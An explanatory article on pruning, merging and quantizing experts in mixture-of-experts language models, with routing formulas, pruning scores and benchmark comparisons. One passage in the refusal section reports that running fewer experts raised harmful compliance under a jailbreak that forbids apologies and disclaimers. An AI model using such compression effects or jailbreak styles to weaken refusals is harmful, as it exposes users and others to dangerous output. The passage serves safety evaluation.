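# How pruning, merging and quantizing experts changes safety behavior in mixture-of-experts models

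## Mixture-of-experts models and why people compress them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model contains many small parallel sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. Most recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have this design. It keeps the computation per word low, but the whole model must still fit in memory, and the largest ones now need more memory than most research groups have. People therefore run reduced copies, made by deleting some of the sub-networks, averaging several into one, or storing the weights with less precision. Their makers mostly test them for accuracy. A good accuracy score does not show whether the copy still refuses dangerous requests, retains rarer facts, and is confident only when it is right. Research on those questions is recent and limited.

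### Inside an MoE layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the hidden states pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. Another small network, the router, picks which experts process each token.

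For a token with hidden state *x*, the router computes one score per expert. In most models a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers *p* that sum to one. The router selects the *k* experts with the highest scores (top-*k* selection), and only those experts run. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a gate weight, which comes from the expert's score, and adds the results. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects; the others are routed experts. As Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues write it in *SafeStart* (2026), the output of the layer is

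$$y(x) = g_s(x)\,f_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

Here *f_s* is the shared expert, *g_s* is its gate, *T_k(x)* is the set of *k* selected experts, *f_i(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *w_i(x)* is its gate weight. In some models *g_s* varies by token, and in others it is always 1. For models without shared experts, the formula has no first term.

An expert multiplies its input *x* by two matrices, passes one result through a smooth on-off function, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and then multiplies that product by a third matrix to return it to the original size. Each entry of the intermediate product is a neuron. The experts' matrices contain nearly all the parameters of a large MoE model.

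In mixture-of-experts models, specialization by subject lies in individual neurons more than in whole experts, despite the name. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored every neuron in six models by how much it contributed on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. The neurons selected from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74%, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. But the neurons for one domain sit in experts that also serve others. Experts in which a given domain was overrepresented made up 13 to 23% of all experts and held 66 to 83% of the neurons that belonged to that domain alone. Deleting one expert can therefore remove some of the model's ability in several subjects, and it is hard to predict which ones.

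### Renormalization

Models differ in how they get from the router's numbers *p* to the gate weights *w*. Some use *p* directly. Others first divide by the total over the selected experts,

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T_k} p_j}$$

so that the weights always sum to one. This rescaling is renormalization.

Suppose a router selects four experts with *p* values of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Without renormalization these are the gate weights, and together they come to 0.65. With it, they become roughly 0.46, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. Now run only three experts instead of four. In the model without renormalization the total falls to 0.60, so the routed experts as a group count for less in the output than they did in training. In the renormalizing model the total stays at one, and the three remaining experts each get a larger weight. The same intervention thus does two different things, depending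 on a setting that many users never look at. (In a downloaded model's configuration file it often goes by the name `norm_topk_prob`.)

Of the nine models that Potraghloo and colleagues studied, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, Ling-lite-1.5 and Moonlight-16B renormalize, although Moonlight scales its weights to sum to 2.446. Qwen1.5-MoE, Qwen2-57B, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and DeepSeek-MoE-16B do not. When the researchers ran about two thirds of the usual number of experts, three models answered harmful requests significantly more often under one common jailbreak. None of the three renormalizes, but two other models that do not renormalize showed no significant rise, so the lack of renormalization is at most part of the explanation.

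### Memory is the constraint

Kimi-K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an example of the problem. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, list it at 1,026.4 billion parameters, of which about 32 billion, or 3%, are active for any one token. Each MoE layer has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which the router selects eight for each token. Processing a token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a dense model with 32 billion parameters.

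A mixture-of-experts model ordinarily keeps all its experts in fast memory, even though each token uses only a few of them. The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, and its choice isn't known until the hidden state reaches that layer. Over a few pages of text, most experts will be used. A machine can keep experts in slower, cheaper memory and fetch them on demand, but fetching takes time.

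Kimi-K2 has 1,026.4 billion parameters. Its weights take about 2,053 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 513 GB at 4 bits.

Removing half of the routed experts removes slightly less than half of the parameters, because attention, the shared experts and a few other parts stay. The two published totals are enough to estimate the reduction. If *R* is the number of parameters in the routed experts and *N* is the number in everything else, then *N* + *R* is 1,026.4 billion. Each token uses everything else plus 8 of every 384 routed experts, so *N* + (8/384)*R* is 32 billion. Solving these gives about 1,016 billion for *R* and 11 billion for *N*. With half of the routed experts gone, about 519 billion parameters remain, which take about 1,037 GB at 16 bits and 259 GB at 4 bits.

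The full 16-bit model needs at least 26 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, the 4-bit model at least seven, and the 4-bit model with half its experts at least four. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than these figures assume, because they also store scaling factors and often keep a few parts at higher precision. A running model also needs memory for the conversation it is processing.

Kimi-K2 is no longer near the top of the range. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. It appears to have remained the largest into December. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which followed in August, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).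 The French company Mistral released the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The Chinese company MiniMax's newest model, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters, so it would not displace Kimi K3 even if its weights were open.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected | Shared |
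|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 512 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,026 billion | 32 billion | 384 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 | 0 |

Which models people use most is harder to establish, because downloads, user-made variants and traffic measure different things. Xinhua reports, citing figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads there over a year and that Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined. Traffic figures come mainly from developers themselves. MiniMax put the use of its 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash at over 100 trillion tokens in the first 72 hours, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026). Safety researchers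 often study smaller models, such as the nine in Potraghloo and colleagues' work, which range from 7 to 57 billion parameters.

In some of the newest releases, the original model is already quantized, so users cannot save memory by going from 16 bits to 4. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the released weights as 4-bit, and the company trained the model to work at that precision from the start of fine-tuning. M3.1 Flash also has its routed experts, but not its shared ones, at 4 bits. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 TB, and Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators.

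### Four ways to cut the cost

| Method | Weights | Router | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert pruning | Whole experts disappear; the rest keep their weights | No longer scores the deleted experts; the next-ranked experts take their tokens | Falls almost in proportion to the experts removed |
| Expert merging | One averaged expert replaces a group | Usually applies the sum of the group's gate weights to the merged expert | Falls much as with pruning |
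| Quantization | All experts stay, with their numbers rounded | Same rule, but rounding errors in the hidden states can tip a close choice | Falls with the bits per number |
| Runtime expert reduction | No change | Same scores, smaller *k* | No change; fewer weights to read per token |

Pruning methods choose which experts to drop using a saliency score, an estimate of how much each expert contributes on some sample text. Merging preserves something from every expert, but the router can no longer weight the experts within a merged group separately. Quantization can use many number formats, which differ in how they allocate their few bits.

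Runtime expert reduction speeds up a model but, unlike the other methods, doesn't help it fit on a smaller machine. Potraghloo and colleagues kept about two thirds of the selected experts and timed six models on a single graphics card. With eight requests running together, the models generated text 15 to 28% faster. With 128 requests, the gain was at most 5% on four of the six, because so many tokens together select almost every expert and the card has to read almost all the weights. Runtime reduction takes one line of configuration in vLLM and llama.cpp, two widely used programs for running models. It creates no new checkpoint, so a person who queries a hosted model has no file to inspect for it.

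People also combine these methods. Lasby and colleagues pruned a copy of Kimi-K2 that had already been quantized to 4 bits. If such a checkpoint behaves oddly, comparing it with the 16-bit original cannot show whether pruning or quantization caused the change.

### Refusal and confidence

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, that is, to decline to give what the user asked for. Users look for ways around this. One way is a jailbreak, which is text wrapped around a request and meant to make the model less likely to refuse, for instance by forbidding it to apologize.

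The harmful compliance rate, often called attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Potraghloo and colleagues gave each model 472 harmful requests from two public collections and had another model, Llama Guard 3, label every response as safe or harmful. Under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, Qwen1.5-MoE had a rate of 46.6% with its usual four routed experts per token and 65.0% with three. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than two points. When human annotators labelled the responses instead, the harmful compliance rate rose by 13.6 points rather than 18.4. The rate therefore depends on the requests, how they are presented and who or what judges the responses, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

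A low rate of harmful responses also doesn't by itself mean that a model is behaving well. A model that refuses every request has a rate of zero, and so does one too damaged to write a sentence. Some of the checkpoints that Lasby and colleagues compressed with unsuitable sample text no longer produced coherent output. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The usual test, XSTest, uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, like how to kill a frozen computer program.

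Confidence calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence may be a number the model states or the probability it assigns to its answer. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty of them are correct. Compression could leave accuracy almost unchanged and still spoil this match, which would make the confidence of little use for deciding which answers to check.

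Calibration can be confused with the calibration set, which is the sample text run through a model during compression to decide which experts to drop or how to round the weights. When a paper describes a checkpoint as "calibrated on C4", it means that the compression used text from C4, a large collection of web pages, and not that the model's confidence is well calibrated.

### The choice of a copy

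A group that wants to study refusal in Kimi-K2 may have only one server with eight 80 GB accelerators. The 16-bit weights do not fit in its 640 GB of memory. A 4-bit copy fits, with a little over 100 GB left for everything else, and a 4-bit copy with half the experts removed fits easily. The group could instead pay a hosting company to run the original. That is enough for counting refusals, provided the host is not serving a compressed copy, but it generally gives no access to the hidden states that an interpretability study needs. The group could also study a smaller model that fits uncompressed, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 61 GB, but it could not then draw conclusions about Kimi-K2.

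The right choice depends on the claim the group wants to make. A refusal rate measured on the half-size copy describes that copy, which may be useful because other people may be running the same file. To apply the finding to Kimi-K2 itself, the group needs evidence that this kind of compression, at this strength, barely changes how often this model refuses. Nobody has published that evidence for most checkpoints, so the group has to either compare the copy with the original on at least a sample of prompts or limit its conclusions to the copy.

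## Pruning and merging experts

A model with half its experts removed can stay close to the original or barely work at all, depending largely on which experts were removed and what processes their tokens instead. Most published pruning and merging methods are one-shot, meaning the model is not retrained afterwards, so any damage stays in the checkpoint.

### One-shot pruning, step by step

1. The maker picks a calibration set and runs it through the original model. For models of up to 110 billion parameters, Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 samples, packed into sequences of 2,048 tokens. For larger models they used 12,228 samples of up to 16,384 tokens each.
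2. In every MoE layer, a script records which experts the router selected for each token, their gate weights, and how large their outputs were.
3. A formula turns these records into one score per expert.
4. The maker deletes the lowest-scoring routed experts in each layer, usually a quarter or a half of them, along with the rows of the router that scored them. Shared experts stay.
5. From then on, the router chooses its top *k* from the experts that are left.

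Pruning does not change *k*, so a pruned model does as much computation per token as before and saves only memory, as Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues point out in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026). The procedure also does not adjust the remaining experts to handle the tokens that the removed experts would have processed.

### How the scores differ

The methods differ mainly in step 3. Let *X_j* be the set of calibration tokens for which the router selected expert *j*, and *n_j* the number of those tokens. As before, *w_j(x)* is the gate weight and *f_j(x)* is the expert's output. Double bars in the formulas below mean the length (norm) of the output vector.

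The simplest score is frequency, the number of times the router selected the expert. A variant called SEER sums the expert's gate weights instead. Expert activation norm (EAN) sums the lengths of the expert's outputs. EASY-EP, as Lasby and colleagues describe it, multiplies each length by its gate weight before summing. Their own score, router-weighted expert activation pruning (REAP), averages these products instead of summing them.

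Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, fit all of these into one formula:

$$S_j(b,\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{n_j^{\,b}} \sum_{x \in X_j} w_j(x)^{\alpha}\, \lVert f_j(x) \rVert^{\beta}$$

Setting *b* to 0 gives a total over tokens, and setting it to 1 gives an average. The exponents α and β control whether gate weights and output lengths count. Frequency sets all three parameters to 0, and REAP sets them all to 1. Liu and colleagues also used the formula to arrive at a new score, mean activation norm (MAN), which averages the output lengths and ignores gate weights.

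Suppose we have to prune one of two experts. Expert A is active on 1,000 calibration tokens, with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output vector of length 2, so its weighted output has length 0.2. Expert B is active on only 10 tokens, with a gate weight of 0.3 and an output vector of length 10, so its weighted output has length 3.0.

| Score | Formula | Expert A | Expert B | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
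| Frequency | $n_j$ | 1,000 | 10 | B |
| SEER | $\sum w_j(x)$ | 100 | 3 | B |
| EAN | $\sum \lVert f_j(x) \rVert$ | 2,000 | 100 | B |
| EASY-EP | $\sum w_j(x) \lVert f_j(x) \rVert$ | 200 | 30 | B |
| REAP | $\frac{1}{n_j}\sum w_j(x) \lVert f_j(x) \rVert$ | 0.2 | 3.0 | A |
| MAN | $\frac{1}{n_j}\sum \lVert f_j(x) \rVert$ | 2 | 10 | A |

Neither answer is wrong. Deleting B removes less in total across the calibration text, 30 units against 200. But B may be a specialist, in which case deleting it would remove a lot from the few tokens that use it. Lasby and colleagues chose an average to protect such experts. However, B's average rests on only ten tokens and could easily be off. An expert that never fires on the calibration text has no average, and no score can measure what an expert does only on other kinds of text. The choice of calibration text therefore matters a great deal, and a poor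 one can leave a copy unable to write working code.

None of the scores accounts for the expert that replaces a deleted one. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing one expert at a time, rerunning the router's selection and measuring the change in the layer's output. They then compared the resulting ranking with the one from the EASY-EP formula. On four models, the experts that the two rankings selected for deletion overlapped by about 95% or more in most cases and by roughly 85% in the worst. But real pruning removes dozens of experts at once, so the expert that would have replaced a deleted one may be gone too.

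### How merging works

Merging requires a way to group experts and a way to average each group. Lasby and colleagues tested two methods.

M-SMoE takes the most frequently used experts, counted across all layers together, as the centers of its groups, so some layers keep more experts than others. Each remaining expert joins the center whose gate weights most resemble its own on the calibration set. Then comes alignment. The neurons inside an expert have no fixed order, so neuron 5 in one expert may do roughly what neuron 90 does in another, and averaging them by position would blur both. M-SMoE reorders each expert's neurons to match the center's as closely as possible. This doesn't change what the expert computes, because the same reordering applies to all three of its matrices. Finally, M-SMoE averages the weights, counting each expert by how often the router used it:

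$$\tilde W = \frac{\sum_i n_i W_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

If one expert fired on 900 tokens and another on 100, the merged expert is 90% the former.

HC-SMoE groups experts with similar outputs. It runs every expert on every calibration token, including tokens that the router sent to other experts, and represents each expert by its average output. Starting with each expert in its own group, it repeatedly joins the two closest groups until it reaches the target number of groups. It then averages the experts in each group by the same formula. Both methods give the merged expert the sum of its members' gate weights.

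The groups are very uneven in size. Lasby and colleagues found that many contained a single expert, which left the rest concentrated in a few large groups. In the extreme case, a layer going from 128 experts to 64 keeps 63 of them untouched and replaces the other 65 with one average. This is close to pruning the 65 and leaving a rough substitute. Capping the groups at 32 experts did not help, and the coding scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell sharply.

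Averaging can do harm because the experts in a group are not near-copies of each other. Lasby and colleagues found that grouped experts are further apart in their weights than a pretrained model's experts are from their own fine-tuned versions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, experts that work on the same tokens also mostly do different things to them. Among pairs of experts that often fire together, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that how often two experts did so correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.21) with how similar they were in the matrix that determines which inputs switch their neurons on, and hardly at all with similarity in the other two matrices.

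### Comparing the two errors

Lasby and colleagues derive the error of each method for the simplest case, in which a layer loses one of two experts, *i* and *j*. Write *s* for their combined gate weight, *w_i* + *w_j*, and *r* for expert *i*'s share of it, *w_i*/*s*. Both vary from token to token. Together the two experts contribute

$$w_i f_i + w_j f_j = s\,\big[\,r f_i + (1-r) f_j\,\big]$$

After merging, the router still sets *s* but no longer controls the mixture inside the brackets. A constant α, fixed at the time of merging, takes the place of *r*. Subtracting the merged contribution from the original one leaves *s*(*r* − α)(*f_i* − *f_j*), so the mean squared error is

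$$E_{\text{merge}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, s^2 \,(r-\alpha)^2\, \lVert f_i - f_j \rVert^2 \,\big]$$

If the three factors vary more or less independently, the best α is the average of *r*, and the error splits into a product:

$$E_{\text{merge}} \approx \mathbb{E}[s^2] \cdot \mathrm{Var}[r] \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_i - f_j \rVert^2$$

The factors in the merging error are the router scale, the variance of the mixing ratio and the gap between the experts. No choice of α brings the error to zero unless the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts compute the same thing.

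Pruning expert *j* changes the output only for tokens that the router used to send to *j*. For those, some other expert *m* moves up into the top *k* with a gate weight *w'_m*. Apart from a rescaling of the other selected experts, the change is the substitution error:

$$w_j f_j - w'_m f_m, \qquad \text{with length at most } \; w_j\big(\lVert f_j \rVert + \lVert f_m \rVert\big)$$

The mixing ratio does not appear here because the router still weights every surviving expert separately. REAP comes from this bound and uses *w_j* times the length of *f_j*, the part that a developer can measure without knowing which expert will replace expert *j*.

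Suppose every output has length 2 and any two outputs are at right angles, so the squared gap between them is 8. Let *s* be 0.3 on every token, and let *r* be 0.9 on half the tokens and 0.1 on the other half. The variance of *r* is 0.16, so merging gives an average squared error of 0.09 × 0.16 × 8, or about 0.115. Pruning *j* removes a gate weight of 0.03 on half the tokens and 0.27 on the other half. If the replacement expert takes over that weight, the average squared error is about 0.295, so merging is better in this example.

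Now suppose *j* is a minor expert. Expert *i* handles 95% of the tokens with a gate weight of 0.3, and *j* handles the other 5% with a gate weight of 0.05. Pruning *j* adds an error of 0.001 per token. Frequency-weighted merging sets α to 0.95 and adds an error of 0.0026, mainly because it slightly changes *i* on all of *i*'s tokens. Pruning is better here, and a good pruning score should identify experts like *j*.

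The derivation is greatly simplified. It treats the merged expert as an average of the two experts' outputs, but real methods average their weights, which gives a different result because experts are nonlinear. It also assumes that the model renormalizes its gate weights. It covers only one layer, although later layers receive altered hidden states and may route them differently. The independence assumption can also fail badly. In the example with the minor expert, the three-factor product is 0.033, more than ten times the exact value.

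The algebra also doesn't establish that pruning is better, because the merging formula gives the smallest error that a fixed mixture can reach, while the pruning formula gives the largest error that a substitution can cause. Setting α to 1, which replaces *j* with *i*, already satisfies a bound of the same form as the one for pruning. Lasby and colleagues write that neither method is clearly superior in all cases. They expect pruning to do better in models with many small experts, where gate weights are low and mixing ratios vary a lot, but this has to be tested by experiment.

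### What the REAP experiments found

Lasby and colleagues compressed seven models, ranging from ERNIE-4.5 (21.9 billion parameters) to Kimi-K2 (one trillion), by removing 25% or 50% of the experts in each. They compared three pruning scores with both merging methods on the five smaller models, but tested only pruning on the two largest. For the coding, writing and math tests, they calibrated each compressed model on text of the same kind as the test.

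The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts gone, on a scale of 0 to 100, show how much depends on the test:

| Copy | Coding | Creative writing | Math | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| REAP | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| EAN | 53.0 | 70.2 | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Frequency | 45.2 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| M-SMoE | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |

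The HC-SMoE copy has the best multiple-choice score of the five but can barely write. The paper reports that it scored 0.008 out of 1 on WildBench, the writing test. A model can do well on the multiple-choice test without being able to write a sentence, because the software only compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers. Earlier studies that favored merging relied on multiple-choice tests like this one.

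HC-SMoE's writing score did not fall to near zero on every model. On GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion parameters, it was 59.3 at the same compression, compared with 83.9 for the original. M-SMoE had the best writing score on Qwen3-30B-A3B and the worst on GLM-4.5-Air. REAP was steadier, and on the five smaller models its coding accuracy fell by an average of 1.9% at 25% compression and 6.9% at 50%, while both merging methods lost more than 5% and more than 20%, respectively. Most of the writing and math figures come from a single run, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Every method lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's multiple-choice score by at least 18 points.

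For the 4-bit version of Kimi-K2, the abstract reports "near-lossless compression" on code generation with half the experts gone. That is accurate for code:

| Kimi-K2 copy | Coding | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-turn tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| REAP, 25% removed | 64.0 | 58.0 | 26.3 | 77.3 |
| EAN, 25% removed | 57.9 | 56.2 | 33.5 | 70.3 |
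| REAP, 50% removed | 62.4 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 64.3 |
| EAN, 50% removed | 48.7 | 57.6 | 17.3 | 58.7 |
| Frequency, 50% removed | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 43.9 |

The REAP copy with half its experts removed writes code about as well as the original and fixes slightly more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Its score on multi-turn tool use falls by more than half, even though the calibration set included function calls and transcripts of coding agents. The same pruning lowered Qwen3-Coder-480B's score on that test only from 38.0 to 37.1, so neither model's result would have predicted the other's.

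The final SWE-bench scores do not show how often a copy failed to produce a valid patch, because the researchers restarted any attempt that ended without one, up to 20 times. The researchers did not test refusal.

### How far a copy drifts as it writes

To see why merged copies do so much worse when they have to write, Lasby and colleagues compared them with the original token by token. At each position in an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Call the original's probabilities *P*, the copy's *Q*, and their average *M*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

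$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum P \log_2 \frac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q \log_2 \frac{Q}{M}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two models agree exactly and 1 when they have no possible token in common. If the original gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%, and the copy gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09.

The researchers gave 100 coding questions to copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B with half as many experts, and plotted how far each copy diverged from the original model at each position in the answer. All the copies start out close to the original, but the merged ones drift away faster than the REAP copy. Small differences can build up because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The merged copies also repeated themselves more. The original model assigned lower probability to their text than to the REAP copy's, and the probability varied more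 from answer to answer.

This result covers only one model and one kind of question, but it matters for testing. The compressed model most resembles the original in the first few tokens of an answer, so a test that looks only at those tokens can miss differences that appear later. The signs to look for in a merged checkpoint are repetition and loss of coherence later in the answer, which a multiple-choice score will not reveal.

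### Which score suits which model

Liu and colleagues (2026) complicate the case for REAP by arguing that no score is best for every purpose and that the choice should depend on what the pruned copy is for. They computed many versions of their formula on general web text, code and math, and checked how closely the resulting lists of experts to delete agreed across the three kinds of text. The lists agreed most when the score ignored both frequency and gate weights, as MAN does. Including frequency or gate weights makes the score depend more on the calibration text, which is a drawback in a general-purpose copy but can be an advantage in a specialized one.

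Their results fit this, with exceptions. They removed 25% of the experts from a newer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, calibrating on general web text, and averaged scores over coding, writing, math and multiple choice. The original model averaged 72.4, compared with 70.7 for the copy pruned with MAN, 61.9 with REAP and 41.1 with frequency. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, the best pruned copy averaged only 23.7, compared with 44.3 for the original. When they calibrated on the same kind of material as the test, totals that include gate weights and output size scored highest in three of six comparisons. The EASY-EP formula won one of those three alone and tied for first in another. EAN, REAP and MAN each won one of the remaining comparisons.

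Chakrabarti and colleagues found that pruning by frequency beat REAP on most of their tests. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 64 most-used of the 128 experts in a layer received 94.5% of the router's selections on Wikipedia text, and about 25 experts were almost never used. With about half the experts removed, the frequency-pruned copy scored 44.6 on MMLU and the REAP copy 32.1, against 77.8 for the original. Lasby and colleagues had found the opposite on the same model and exam, with 39.7 for frequency and 49.6 for REAP. Chakrabarti and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. They did not evaluate the text the copies generate, where frequency-pruned copies have failed most visibly.

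Scores based on the router's preferences may not work at all for some models, because their routers barely prefer one expert over another. During training, developers usually add a penalty for using experts unevenly. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) put this penalty for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 900 times that of the older Mixtral-8x7B. For each token, the gpt-oss-20b router spreads probability over the experts at 91% of the maximum possible evenness, compared with 74% for Mixtral.

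In tests that removed a quarter of a model's experts, researchers found a trade-off between abilities. The copy pruned with REAP scored 73.3 on a math competition, close to the original's 76.7, but dropped from 64.5 to 47.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A copy pruned by total router probability scored higher on GPQA (56.9) but much lower in math (46.7). The margins of error are wide, at nearly ten points either way for REAP's math score. The researchers' own method, MESA, measures how much each of six subjects uses each expert and repeatedly raises the scores of experts that serve whichever subject is losing most. It reached 63.3 in math and 65.5 on GPQA.

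Lower perplexity is supposed to be better, but it was a poor guide to these results. The original model's perplexity was 126 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Deleting experts at random lowered it to 41, but accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 88.9% to 78.5%. The REAP copy had the highest perplexity, 145, and solved 89.3% of the problems. On Mixtral, however, perplexity and accuracy worsened together. The study included only one evenly routed model, so it is hard to say whether the routing caused the difference. The original model's high perplexity also suggests that plain encyclopedia text was a poor test for it.

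### Pruning and merging together

Experts that resemble each other are good candidates for merging, while an expert unlike any other is better deleted. *PRIME* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimization program to choose between the two. In each layer, the program makes each expert the center of a group, merges it into another expert's group, or deletes it. Merging an expert adds its frequency times the distance between its average output and the center's to the objective, and deleting it adds its frequency times a fixed penalty. The program minimizes the total while keeping the required number of experts. Because merged groups need a combined gate weight, the method also fits a new router to approximate the old router's totals for each group.

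Huang and colleagues cut Qwen3-30B-A3B from 128 experts per layer to 72. The copy made with PRIME, their own program, solved 87.5% of grade-school math problems, compared with 91.4% for the original, 64.1% for the REAP copy and 54.7% for the HC-SMoE copy. When they restricted PRIME to one operation at a time, merging alone scored higher than pruning alone in both math (85.6% versus 77.0%) and coding (72.8% versus 54.8%), which contradicts the main finding of Lasby and colleagues.

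Differences in calibration may explain part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues used 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens from a mixture of web text, code and math, and ran every test on the same copy of the model. Lasby and colleagues used many more samples and made a separate copy for each kind of task. With Huang and colleagues' total of 65,536 tokens and eight experts per token, the average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes about 4,096 tokens, and a rarely used specialist processes far fewer. That is little data for a score like REAP, which needs a reliable average for each expert.

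Pruning can also reduce performance on long documents. Removing a quarter of the experts from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with REAP lowered its score on LongBench, a test of long-document tasks, from 54.3 to 37.8, while removing the same share with PRIME lowered it only to 53.4. Lasby and colleagues, who calibrated on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, removed 30% of the experts from the smaller Kimi-Linear-48B and saw no loss on a newer version of the test. Short calibration samples may explain the REAP model's drop on Qwen, but the models and tests differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Anyone who needs a pruned model to handle long inputs should test it on them directly. Huang and colleagues note that their evaluation may miss changes in safety-critical settings and advise testing compressed models again before specialized use.

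A compromise that needs fewer resources is to replace each deleted expert with a constant. *MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) deletes experts that have low gate weights and nearly constant outputs, and stores each one's average output as a single vector. The router can still send tokens to the deleted expert's slot, where they all receive the same vector, scaled by each token's gate weight. With 25% of its experts replaced, Qwen2-57B-A14B lost 0.14 points on average over nine question-answering tasks. These tasks don't require the model to write anything, so errors that the constants cause on unusual inputs could easily go unnoticed.

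### Cuts within experts

Since specialization by subject lies more in individual neurons than in whole experts, it makes sense to trim every expert instead of deleting some. *GS-MoE* (Cary, Jin et al., 2026) keeps all the experts but reduces the number of neurons in each one. It also sorts the experts into groups that share some of their matrices. Each expert first compresses its input with a matrix shared by its group, then applies smaller matrices of its own. The number of neurons an expert kept had about zero correlation with how much traffic it received.

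After a 60% reduction in total parameters, DeepSeek-MoE-16B's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 56% to 50%. With an older method that deletes whole experts, it fell to 38%. Qwen2-57B-A14B's average stayed at 59%, but the model became clearly worse at predicting text, with perplexity on WikiText-2 rising from 5.1 to 7.9.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also keep every expert and leave the router unchanged. Their method, LorExperts, groups the experts and stores the most-used expert in each group in full. It stores each of the others as that expert plus a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices and takes little space. With the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B compressed by about 50%, one version scored 54.1 on MMLU, well above the pruned and merged copies in the same study but 24 points below the original.

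Keeping the router's full set of choices is appealing if the goal is a compressed model that behaves like the original. So far, the evidence for both methods consists of perplexity and multiple-choice results. HC-SMoE looked best on that kind of test even though the model it produced could barely write.

### What each method costs

Making a compressed copy takes little compute. The pruning scores require a single pass over the calibration set and use only the experts that the router selects anyway. HC-SMoE has to run every expert on every token, which means 16 times as many expert computations for a model with 128 experts and eight active. The whole PRIME procedure took three and a half minutes on Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 15 minutes on the 122-billion-parameter model.

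The method matters more for what a user can do with the model file. Pruned and merged checkpoints can keep the standard layout, so ordinary software can run them. LorExperts and GS-MoE replace the experts' matrices with factors, so running them requires extra code. Pruning works directly on a quantized model, but merging combines weights that have different scaling factors, so the result has to be quantized again.

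Saving memory can also make a model faster. Huang and colleagues served the original Qwen3-30B-A3B and a merged version with 96 experts per layer on one 80 GB card. The merged model left room for more than twice as many tokens of ongoing conversation, and with 128 requests at a time it produced text 1.74 times as fast. With a single request, it was little or no faster.

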